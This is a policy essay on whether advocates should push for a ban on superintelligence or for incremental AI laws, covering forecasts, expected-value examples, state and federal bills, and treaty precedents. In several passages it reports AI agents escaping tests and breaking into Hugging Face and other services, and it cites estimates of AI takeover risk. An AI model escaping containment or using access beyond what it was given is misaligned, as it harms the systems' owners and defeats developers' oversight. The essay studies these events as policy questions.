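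Legislators have been much more willing to ban particular uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited several since February 2025. For example, companies may not use AI to infer employees' emotions at work or build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The highest fine for a prohibited use is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Act regulates general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, rather than banning them, and the maximum fine for breaking those rules is less than half as large.

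The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 bans sexual deepfakes in the United States, with prison terms of up to two years, or three if the victim is a child. The House passed it 409–2, the Senate passed it unanimously, and Trump signed it, although he has resisted broader AI regulation. In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill to criminalise AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children, with sentences of up to five years. That offence covers the tool as well as the images, but it depends on what the tool was designed to do, not on how capable it is.

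Some opponents of SB 1047 had asked for this kind of law. Goldman quotes Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, who called the bill unreasonable but said he would "love to see" rules against deepfake pornography. Such rules protect identifiable victims, and a court can recognise an offence by looking at the picture. They also cost the leading developers little, since none depends on selling sexual deepfakes.

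Whether a demand becomes law seems to depend more on what companies and governments would lose than on whether it targets a specific use of AI. AB 1064 targeted a specific use, but it failed because it might have closed a large market. The EU banned live facial recognition by police but made exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes, because governments wanted to keep using the technology.

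Data centres are an even clearer counterexample, because a law against building one limits neither how AI is used nor how capable it can be. Data centre opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter (Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026), while some other places only set conditions. The votes matched national opinion. In a Gallup poll cited in the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), 71% of people opposed having AI data centres built in their area.

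The campaign in Howell Township, Michigan, shows why local bans are easier to win. Residents would have had to live beside a proposed billion-dollar data centre, while most of its users lived elsewhere. In September 2025 hundreds of people attended a planning meeting about the project, and more than 100 spoke against it. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, although Understanding AI argues that data centres use little compared with farms and factories. The township imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew.

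A similar demand has done badly at national level. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. One experienced forecaster put the bill's chances at "less than zero". A town that refuses a data centre loses some tax revenue and can expect another town to accept the project, whereas Congress would be restraining an entire industry. Local bans may only move construction elsewhere. After residents of Matthews, North Carolina, resisted one project, its developer proposed another about 100 miles north.

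A ban on superintelligence has few of these advantages. It would be very costly for some of the world's richest companies, and the people it is meant to protect have not yet been harmed. The Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a more concrete example, and Sanders cited it when he announced his bill, according to Axios. But legislators can respond to an escaped agent by requiring better containment, as Newsom's recommendations do, without accepting that nobody should build superintelligence.

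## What waiting costs

A campaign that would win a ban in ten years is little use if a company builds an uncontrollable AI system in two. The same goes for a reform campaign that needs several laws, each building on the one before. Which law advocates should ask for therefore depends partly on how much time they think they have.

Trevor Levin argued for small wins in 2024, but said that if timelines were about three years, he would prefer a 2% chance at a policy that would work.

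Even Levin's exception holds only if small wins reduce the risk very little by themselves. A 2% chance of removing the whole risk cuts it by 2% on average. A modest law with a 60% chance of passing would do better if it cut the risk by more than 3.3%.

### How much time forecasters think is left

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, three years after Levin's remark, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

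Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, one of the two non-profits that examined OpenAI's escaped agents. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%.

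Paul Christiano has also become much more alarmed. In 2023 he doubted that governments would adopt a long pause without clearer evidence of danger. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He has just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

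Other forecasters expect a longer wait. One is the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who debates Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Respondents to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, also gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (LEAP, 2026).

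| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | About a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029; full automation around 2040 |
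| LEAP's median expert | April–May 2026 | An 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it comes, even odds that it comes by 2050 |

The most detailed reply to the AI Futures Project is Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli points out that METR measured the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this is happening, but expect AI to have trouble gathering the data needed to master other fields. He also thinks Anthropic's progress is due in large part to the extra computing power it has probably given its researchers for experiments.

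Tadepalli also distrusts what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. In informal polls, they reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep their best models instead of an older one. The median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) similarly found that extrapolations from METR's tests gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's models could reliably manage in the company's own research.

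People who expect fast AI progress and people who doubt it have both been wrong before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Their forecast dates also change a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months.

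The panel's record suggests the opposite bias. LEAP's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites earlier work showing that experts and skilled forecasters had underestimated progress on three tests of AI. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. One of Anthropic's models reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel answered six months before METR published its estimate, so the panel would probably give earlier dates today.

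Given this disagreement, Mowshowitz (2026) sensibly concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it would take until after 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without a crisis. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at a little under 50%.

Both camps face delays. New York's new AI office does not have to publish its first report until 2028, and a federal ban before 2029 would need President Trump's consent or many Republican votes. People who expect advanced AI soonest have therefore started asking for steps that don't require legislation. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano on the companies' work to improve their algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." Lifland and his co-authors want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

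### A worked example with invented numbers

Longer timelines give reformers more time to build on small wins, but a simple calculation shows that they favour reformers only under a particular condition.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an advocacy group can run one campaign in each yearly legislative session. A campaign for a ban has a 4% chance of succeeding in any session, and a ban would cut the risk of catastrophe by 80%. A campaign for a modest reform has a 60% chance, and each reform would cut the remaining risk by 5%.

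In one session, the ban campaign cuts the risk by an average of 3.2% (4% × 80%), and the reform campaign by 3.0% (60% × 5%).

Over four sessions, the ban has an 84.9% chance (0.96⁴) of failing every time, and so a 15.1% chance of passing. The average cut in risk is 80% of that, or 12.1%. Each session of reform leaves an average of 97% of the risk, so four leave 88.5% (0.97⁴), a cut of 11.5%. The ban campaign's average cut is still slightly larger, so extra time alone does not favour reform.

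These results are so close that a small change could reverse them. If a ban cut the risk by only 60%, for example, one session of campaigning for it would be worth 2.4%, less than a session of reform. But the calculation has so far left out Levin's main claim, that a small win makes the next demand easier.

Suppose the group campaigns for a reform in the first session and for a ban in the next three. If the reform fails, the ban's chance of passing stays at 4% per session. If the reform passes, it might raise that chance to 8% by giving officials experience and legal powers, or lower it to 2% if legislators decided that they had already dealt with the problem.

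| | Reform raises the ban's chance to 8% | No effect: 4% | Reform lowers it to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ban then passes within three sessions | 22.1% | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| Average cut in risk if the reform passed | 21.8% | 13.8% | 9.5% |
| Average cut in risk if the reform failed | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Overall average | 16.8% | 11.9% | 9.4% |

In the most favourable case, the ban has a 0.92³, or 77.9%, chance of failing all three times, and so a 22.1% chance of passing. Since a ban removes 80% of the risk, three sessions of campaigning for it leave 82.3% of the risk on average. The reform has already cut the risk to 95% of its original level, so the two together leave 95% × 82.3%, or 78.2%, which is a cut of 21.8%.

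If the reform fails, the ban has a 4% chance of passing per session, or 11.5% in total, and the average cut is 80% of that, or 9.2%. The reform passes 60% of the time, so the overall average is 60% × 21.8% plus 40% × 9.2%, or 16.8%. If the ban's chance after a successful reform is 2%, the overall average is 60% × 9.5% plus 40% × 9.2%, or 9.4%.

Starting with reform is therefore much better than four sessions of campaigning for a ban if reform makes a ban more likely, and clearly worse if it makes one less likely. If reform has no effect on the chance of a ban, the order hardly matters. The two strategies break even when the chance of a ban after a successful reform is about 4.1% per session, barely above the original 4%. With these numbers, the effect of one campaign on the other matters far more than which is slightly better alone.

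A reform can help a ban only if there is a later session in which to pass the ban. With only one session, the group has to choose, and the ban campaign produces a slightly larger average cut, 3.2% compared with 3.0% for the reform. With two sessions, starting with a reform that doubled the ban's chance would bring the average cut to 7.9%, compared with 6.3% for two attempts at a ban. So even someone who expects a crisis within two years might start with a reform, if they were confident that it would help the ban.

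The example overstates the value of slow campaigns because it gives a law passed in the fourth session the same weight as one passed in the first. If a quarter of the risk instead fell in each session, and laws took effect the session after they passed, either campaign would lose more than half its value because its laws would come too late for much of the risk. The average cut in risk from four sessions of campaigning would fall from 12.1% to 4.7% for a ban and from 11.5% to 4.4% for reform.

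### Who pays for the delay

The risk added by delaying a law depends on how dangerous each year is. If the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year is 10%, as Christiano suggests, and a law would cut that risk by 80%, then delaying the law by a year adds eight percentage points of risk.

LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) implies that waiting adds far less risk. The median expert surveyed put the chance by 2030 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years at 1% if AI advances rapidly, and at 0.08% if it advances slowly. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% a year, so the same delay would add less than 0.2 points. The estimates don't cover exactly the same event, because a takeover need not kill that many people. But someone who accepts Christiano's figure has about 50 times as much reason to hurry, and will find it hard to be patient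 with a strategy of yearly reports and gradual amendments.

People also suffer while campaigners hold out for a ban. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median forecast from a panel of experts was $35 billion in 2028 with slow AI progress and $50 billion with rapid progress, and many of the experts blamed deepfakes and personalised messages. A ban on superintelligence would not stop fraudsters from using the models they already have. If a modest law could prevent 5% of the losses forecast under slow progress, passing it a year late would cost victims $1.75 billion.

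AI well below superintelligence could also cause larger accidents. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They most often expected the cause to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Testing, security standards and incident reports might prevent some of these accidents whether or not a ban passes.

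Groups that campaign for a ban can also support incremental reforms. The Future of Life Institute supports both, and the Sanders–Casar bill would impose a ban and create a regulator. A ban campaign hinders reform only where it takes money, staff or legislators' time that a reform would otherwise have received, or where campaigners reject a useful bill as too weak.

**A successful ban would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.** Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants developers to slow down, because he thinks precautions need time to catch up.

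LEAP's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives more cautious estimates of what is at stake. The median expert expected 500,000 people to die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it was slow. The forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 with rapid progress and 85 without it. The slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, is the closest in the survey to a world with a ban. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of the deaths from the three diseases.

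These estimates allow a rough comparison with the risk. For 2050, the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, a tenth of the population, the extra four points would mean 32 million expected deaths. If the yearly gap in deaths from the three diseases grew steadily from nothing in 2030 to about 1.1 million in 2050, slow progress would lead to about 11 million more deaths from those diseases. On these figures, slow progress would prevent more deaths than it caused. But the comparison leaves out cancer and heart disease, and a decade of extra life could reverse the result if most of the world gained it. It also leaves out the people who would never be born if the catastrophe caused human extinction.

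The case for a ban is stronger if governments can lift it. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, because bad rules usually cause an unintended slowdown. She sees little risk that people would stop developing AI and then fail to restart for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to a burning person who won't let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again.

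wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks the fear is justified. AI progress depends on enormous investment, and investors frighten easily. If a pause drove them away, the only remaining source of progress would be the gradual improvement of computer chips, and society might never develop superintelligence at all. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

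Grace's view seems more plausible for a short pause, because investors will have good reason to return if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe. But wolajacy's objection is harder to dismiss for a ban that lasts several generations, and it applies fully to Stop AI, which never wants development to resume.

The AI Futures Project and Amodei disagree about how long a slowdown would need to be. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the US was serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without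 falling behind.

### Whether a later ban would be harder or easier

A group that starts with reform also has to consider whether a ban will still be possible by the time it asks for one.

More efficient algorithms would make a later ban harder to enforce. Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year (another invented figure). A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the law.

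Christiano also worries about theft. He told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and then tried to delay using it, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak. A government order to delete the model would not stop a rival that had learned the techniques from building its own. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms before they have something that dangerous to steal.

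Political opposition may grow too. AI companies already spend tens of millions of dollars on elections, and they will have more to spend and more to protect if their revenue keeps rising. Their customers will also have more to lose. The LEAP panel estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to go without AI for a month in 2026, and expected this to rise to $1,500 in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. A ban on superintelligence would let people keep the chatbots they have, but companies could easily persuade some of them otherwise.

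On the other hand, the danger is becoming easier to see. The argument for waiting, as made in the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, is that "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." California's proposed limits on AI research would have been politically unthinkable a year before rogue agents made the news. In June 2026 the US government also used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. LEAP's experts gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would block or limit the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

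Waiting would probably make a ban harder to enforce, because the techniques spread a little further every month. A frightening accident would probably make a ban easier to pass, but public opinion may not change without one, and it may come too late or never happen. MIRI fears that there would be no useful warning. Some of LEAP's forecasters instead expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

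Advocates who are counting on such a warning can at least shorten the delay after it by having legislative text ready. SB 53 gave California's legislators a text to amend, and ControlAI's draft could do the same for legislators in Britain.

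## Whether small reforms lead to larger ones or replace them

The best order of campaigns depends mostly on whether one win makes the next easier, so advocates need to know what legislators tend to do after passing a weak law. In his ratchet argument, Trevor Levin treats weak laws as steps toward stronger ones. If he is right, advocates can expect legislators to tighten a weak rule within a few years, and other legislatures to copy it and add to it. Critics suspect that weak laws take the place of strong ones. If they are right, advocates can expect the public to lose interest once a law passes, companies to cite it when they oppose a stricter one, and legislatures that were ready to go further to settle for the weak version.

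New York looks like a case of a smaller reform replacing a larger one. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California then enacted the milder SB 53. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it close to California's text, removing the prohibition and cutting the maximum fines by 90%. But without SB 53 to copy, she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

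By contrast, Illinois added yearly outside audits, the first any state had required for frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). California's AB 1 would also tighten SB 53.

A law can also be weakened after it passes, as happened in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies on notices to the public, and the privacy group EPIC said it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The original act had not yet taken effect, so no officials or beneficiaries with experience of it could defend it. New York's law will be in a similar position until January 2027.

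### Whether preventing accidents prevents a ban

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argued in 2025 that preventing small AI accidents could make extinction more likely if only a ban can save humanity. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) set out this argument and reply to it in *Automation and its Discontents*. The argument is that a lasting ban needs strong public support, and people are unlikely to support one until they have seen AI do serious harm. Safety research and safety laws prevent some of that harm, so they might lower "the chance of banning capability-improving AI research". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

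Older movements have faced similar choices. Sterri and Skjelbred mention socialists who feared that social democratic reforms would pacify the working class, and animal abolitionists who worry that better conditions on farms make farming look acceptable.

Nobody knows whether a deadly AI accident would raise or lower the chance of a ban. The argument is tempting because even a small increase could save far more people than the accident killed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident killed 1,000 people and raised the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and that a ban would cut the chance of extinction by ten points. The accident would then save 0.01 × 0.10 × 8 billion, or 8 million, expected lives. But if legislators responded with a modest law that satisfied the public, and the chance of a ban fell by one point, the accident would add 8 million expected deaths to the 1,000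 certain ones.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also think accidents are an unreliable way to bring about a ban. If a system kills a few people, the companies that profit from it can call the failure a fixable glitch, and if it nearly wipes out humanity, it may be too late to regain control. Like MIRI, they worry most that there may be no warning shots at all.

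They also point out that it is hard to exploit an accident convincingly "if you have done nothing to prevent it". Suppose a safety group finds a flaw in a hospital's AI system, keeps quiet, and demands a ban after patients die. If its emails came out, news coverage would focus on the group. This objection applies most to people who could have prevented the harm, such as safety researchers and auditors, and hardly at all to a campaign group that had warned of the danger but had no power to stop it. Such a group can use an accident freely without having to claim that accidents should be allowed to happen.

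The argument also assumes that the public learns about danger only when people get hurt. An incident-reporting law could reveal near misses while other rules prevented injuries. The reasoning of Cappelen and his colleagues therefore implies that campaigners for a ban should support disclosure laws, provided that the reports are public and detailed. California's yearly report will contain only anonymised information, so it may do little to alarm the public.

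### Anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather campaign on unemployment. They expect rapid automation to anger workers in many countries at once, and think companies would find mass layoffs harder to dismiss than a malfunction. Unions could demand a global freeze on frontier AI to protect jobs, and the freeze would also protect humanity. Small businesses might join them if AI threatened their income.

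This plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappeared gradually, workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments could calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

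They consider speeding up automation ethically dubious, but less so than exploiting accidents, since most people accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment could help bring authoritarians to power, raise international tensions and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. Campaigners would again have a credibility problem, because workers are unlikely to follow people who helped eliminate their jobs. One group could speed up automation while another organised the workers, but public knowledge of the plan would undermine it, and it has already been published in a journal.

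The backlash might also come too late, if AI becomes dangerous before companies use it widely. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will not pay for ever larger models unless earlier ones make money, so automation should come before the danger. Their argument is less reassuring if the danger arises inside the laboratory, as it did with the attack on Hugging Face.

American unions have entered the debate, so far to defend state laws. In June 2026 the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, opposed a federal plan to override them, according to the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. The same month, Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company and might pay dividends to citizens. OpenAI had suggested a public wealth fund in April. A concession like this could reduce workers' anger, and voters who received a yearly cheque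 from AI companies would have a reason to oppose a ban on those companies' most advanced products.

### The agent escapes as a partial test

In the summer of 2026, models escaped from tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which offers a partial test of these arguments. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had got into four services besides Hugging Face, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The escapes were mild warning shots because nobody was physically hurt, but they showed a real loss of control and received wide attention.

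| Date in 2026 | What followed | Type of measure | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Bills in Congress on testing, shutdown and audits | Limited rules | None had become law |
| August–November | California's investigation of OpenAI, then a lawsuit | Use of existing law | In court |
| September | The Sanders–Casar and Sobel bills | Bans | Neither had passed |
| September | The White House accord | Voluntary commitments | In effect, with the first deadlines at the end of the month |
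| October | The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Use of existing law | Under assessment |
| November | The non-profits' lawsuit in San Francisco | A halt ordered by a court | In court |
| November | Newsom's recommendations | Binding limits short of a ban | Bills to follow |

The incidents put bans on the agenda, but the only new measure to take effect so far is voluntary. That fits Sterri and Skjelbred's view that accidents are unreliable more than it fits the hope that an accident will unite the world behind a ban.

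How people explained the incidents also matters. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. Meta blamed a configuration mistake. Both explanations make the problem sound fixable. Sanders took the same events as proof that companies were losing control of their technology. But he had already tried to halt data centre construction in March, so he may have been inclined to that view before the incidents.

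Some of the July bills were less a response to the escapes than their dates suggest. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, so he must have prepared it earlier. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The most detailed bill of that week, the FRONTIER Act, was a revision of a draft its sponsors had published in June.

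Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington's mood to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for checking frontier models before release. The announcement of Mythos's abilities had therefore prompted a reluctant administration to take a small step before anyone had heard of the escapes. This weakens the case for letting accidents happen, since a demonstration can alarm officials without harming anyone.

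Five months is too short to tell whether the modest responses will lead to stronger ones. If companies answer the next bill by pointing to the auditors they hired under the White House accord, that will be evidence that small reforms replace larger ones. California's new bills are some evidence against this, because they came after the accord and would require much more.

### The ozone treaty and the landmine ban

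Two international campaigns have run long enough to judge their results. In one, governments began with partial cuts and reached a near-total phase-out. In the other, campaigners gave up on a weak treaty and won a ban outside it.

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. Public interest then faded, a 1980 plan for wider limits was not adopted, and other uses kept growing. The partial ban seems to have replaced a broader one for several years.

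The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, began with partial limits that governments later expanded into a full phase-out. They signed it in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and required a 50% cut by the end of the century. In 1990 members replaced the cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them comply. Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

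The treaty's design made this tightening easier. Experts had to review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority could then deepen the cuts for every member without a new round of ratification. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Producers could also profit by selling replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

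AI has some of these features. A few companies train the leading models, and regulators can measure the computing power they use. But refrigerator makers could switch to another gas, while companies that want superintelligence have no substitute unless narrower systems turn out to be nearly as profitable. Partial cuts are also less useful for AI. Halving CFC emissions prevented much of the damage, but halving the number of companies that try to build superintelligence might only delay its arrival.

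Legislators writing AI laws could still copy the procedure for tightening. SB 53 lacks one because every update has to pass the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which could become stricter over time. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the official could "increase" the thresholds of computing power and spending that bring a developer under the law, and mentions no power to lower them. If the thresholds can only rise, the law would cover fewer dangerous models each year as training becomes more efficient.

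**The landmine campaign succeeded by leaving the official talks.** Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, as governments were preparing to revise a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. The revision they agreed in May 1996 disappointed the campaigners. It let armies keep using antipersonnel mines, but required that the mines be detectable and that those outside marked and guarded areas self-destruct. It gave countries up to nine years to meet some of these rules.

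That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. The old talks had required consensus, which let countries that wanted exceptions block an agreement, but those countries could not block the new talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, although all five accepted the weaker rules of 1996.

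The weak agreement therefore did not prevent the ban, and it still restrains countries that reject the ban. Campaigners seem to have succeeded partly because they refused to call the weak agreement a victory. They could also point to thousands of maimed civilians, and most armies could manage without the weapon. Confidence that armies can manage without it has since fallen. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack, so a complete ban can also be reversed.

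The comparison is less encouraging for AI. Each country that gave up mines made people safer even if the great powers kept theirs. A superintelligence ban without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers, and supporters of a ban believe one uncontrolled system anywhere could kill everyone. Willing governments could still agree on definitions and inspections in a separate treaty and try to persuade the two powers later.

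### Federal laws that replace state ones

Preemption is the clearest way for a small federal reform to replace larger state ones, and each reform a state passes strengthens the industry's case for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the Computer & Communications Industry Association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Using its own assumptions, the association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

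Advocates found it easy to oppose preemption that offered nothing in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes opponents as different as the Teamsters union, the Institute for Family Studies and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. EPIC replied that a president has no authority to erase state laws.

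Advocates divided in 2026, when members of Congress proposed federal safety rules in exchange for a pause on some state regulation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

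Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports that Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups urged congressional leaders to reject the draft AI preemption bill. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but wanted states to keep leading. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws.

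The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, now supported the bill, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while Encode's Nathan Calvin described it as a step in the right direction with important problems left to solve. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from Trahan's office that leaves out the bill's harshest critics.

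Most of the bill is stronger than the state laws it would displace. Large developers would need yearly audits, and the largest would also have to give a licensed outside body continuous access to judge whether their precautions were good enough. Loss of control would count as a reportable incident, which might have covered the Hugging Face attack that SB 53 missed. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding.

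In return, states could not place new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the restriction targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the states would lose their powers at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, also wants state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready. If the bill passed and the auditors never became effective, the country could end up with weaker oversight than it has now.

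ARI also criticises the July bill for having no end date. The June draft would have restrained states for three years, whereas the July bill would restrain them on fewer subjects but permanently. This difference matters little to someone who expects superintelligence by 2029, but for anyone with longer timelines the permanent clause is much worse, because it would stop states from trying stricter audits that Congress might later copy. ARI further objects that developers would decide whether to release a dangerous model by weighing its benefits against its risks. Under that test, a company that expected its model to cure cancer could accept a considerable chance of catastrophe.

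The preemption clause would affect some strong state measures less than weak ones. It covers transparency, audits and incident reports, so it would probably block a state from requiring evaluators inside companies. It does not clearly cover a state limit on the computing power companies devote to AI research, although companies would surely argue in court that such a limit conflicted with the federal system.

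None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan proposed a major change to the FRONTIER Act called floor preemption, under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. She has not released the full text, and a court or an official would still have to decide which laws are stricter. For example, if a state required incident reports within 24 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident than the federal rule, both sides could claim that their rule was stricter.

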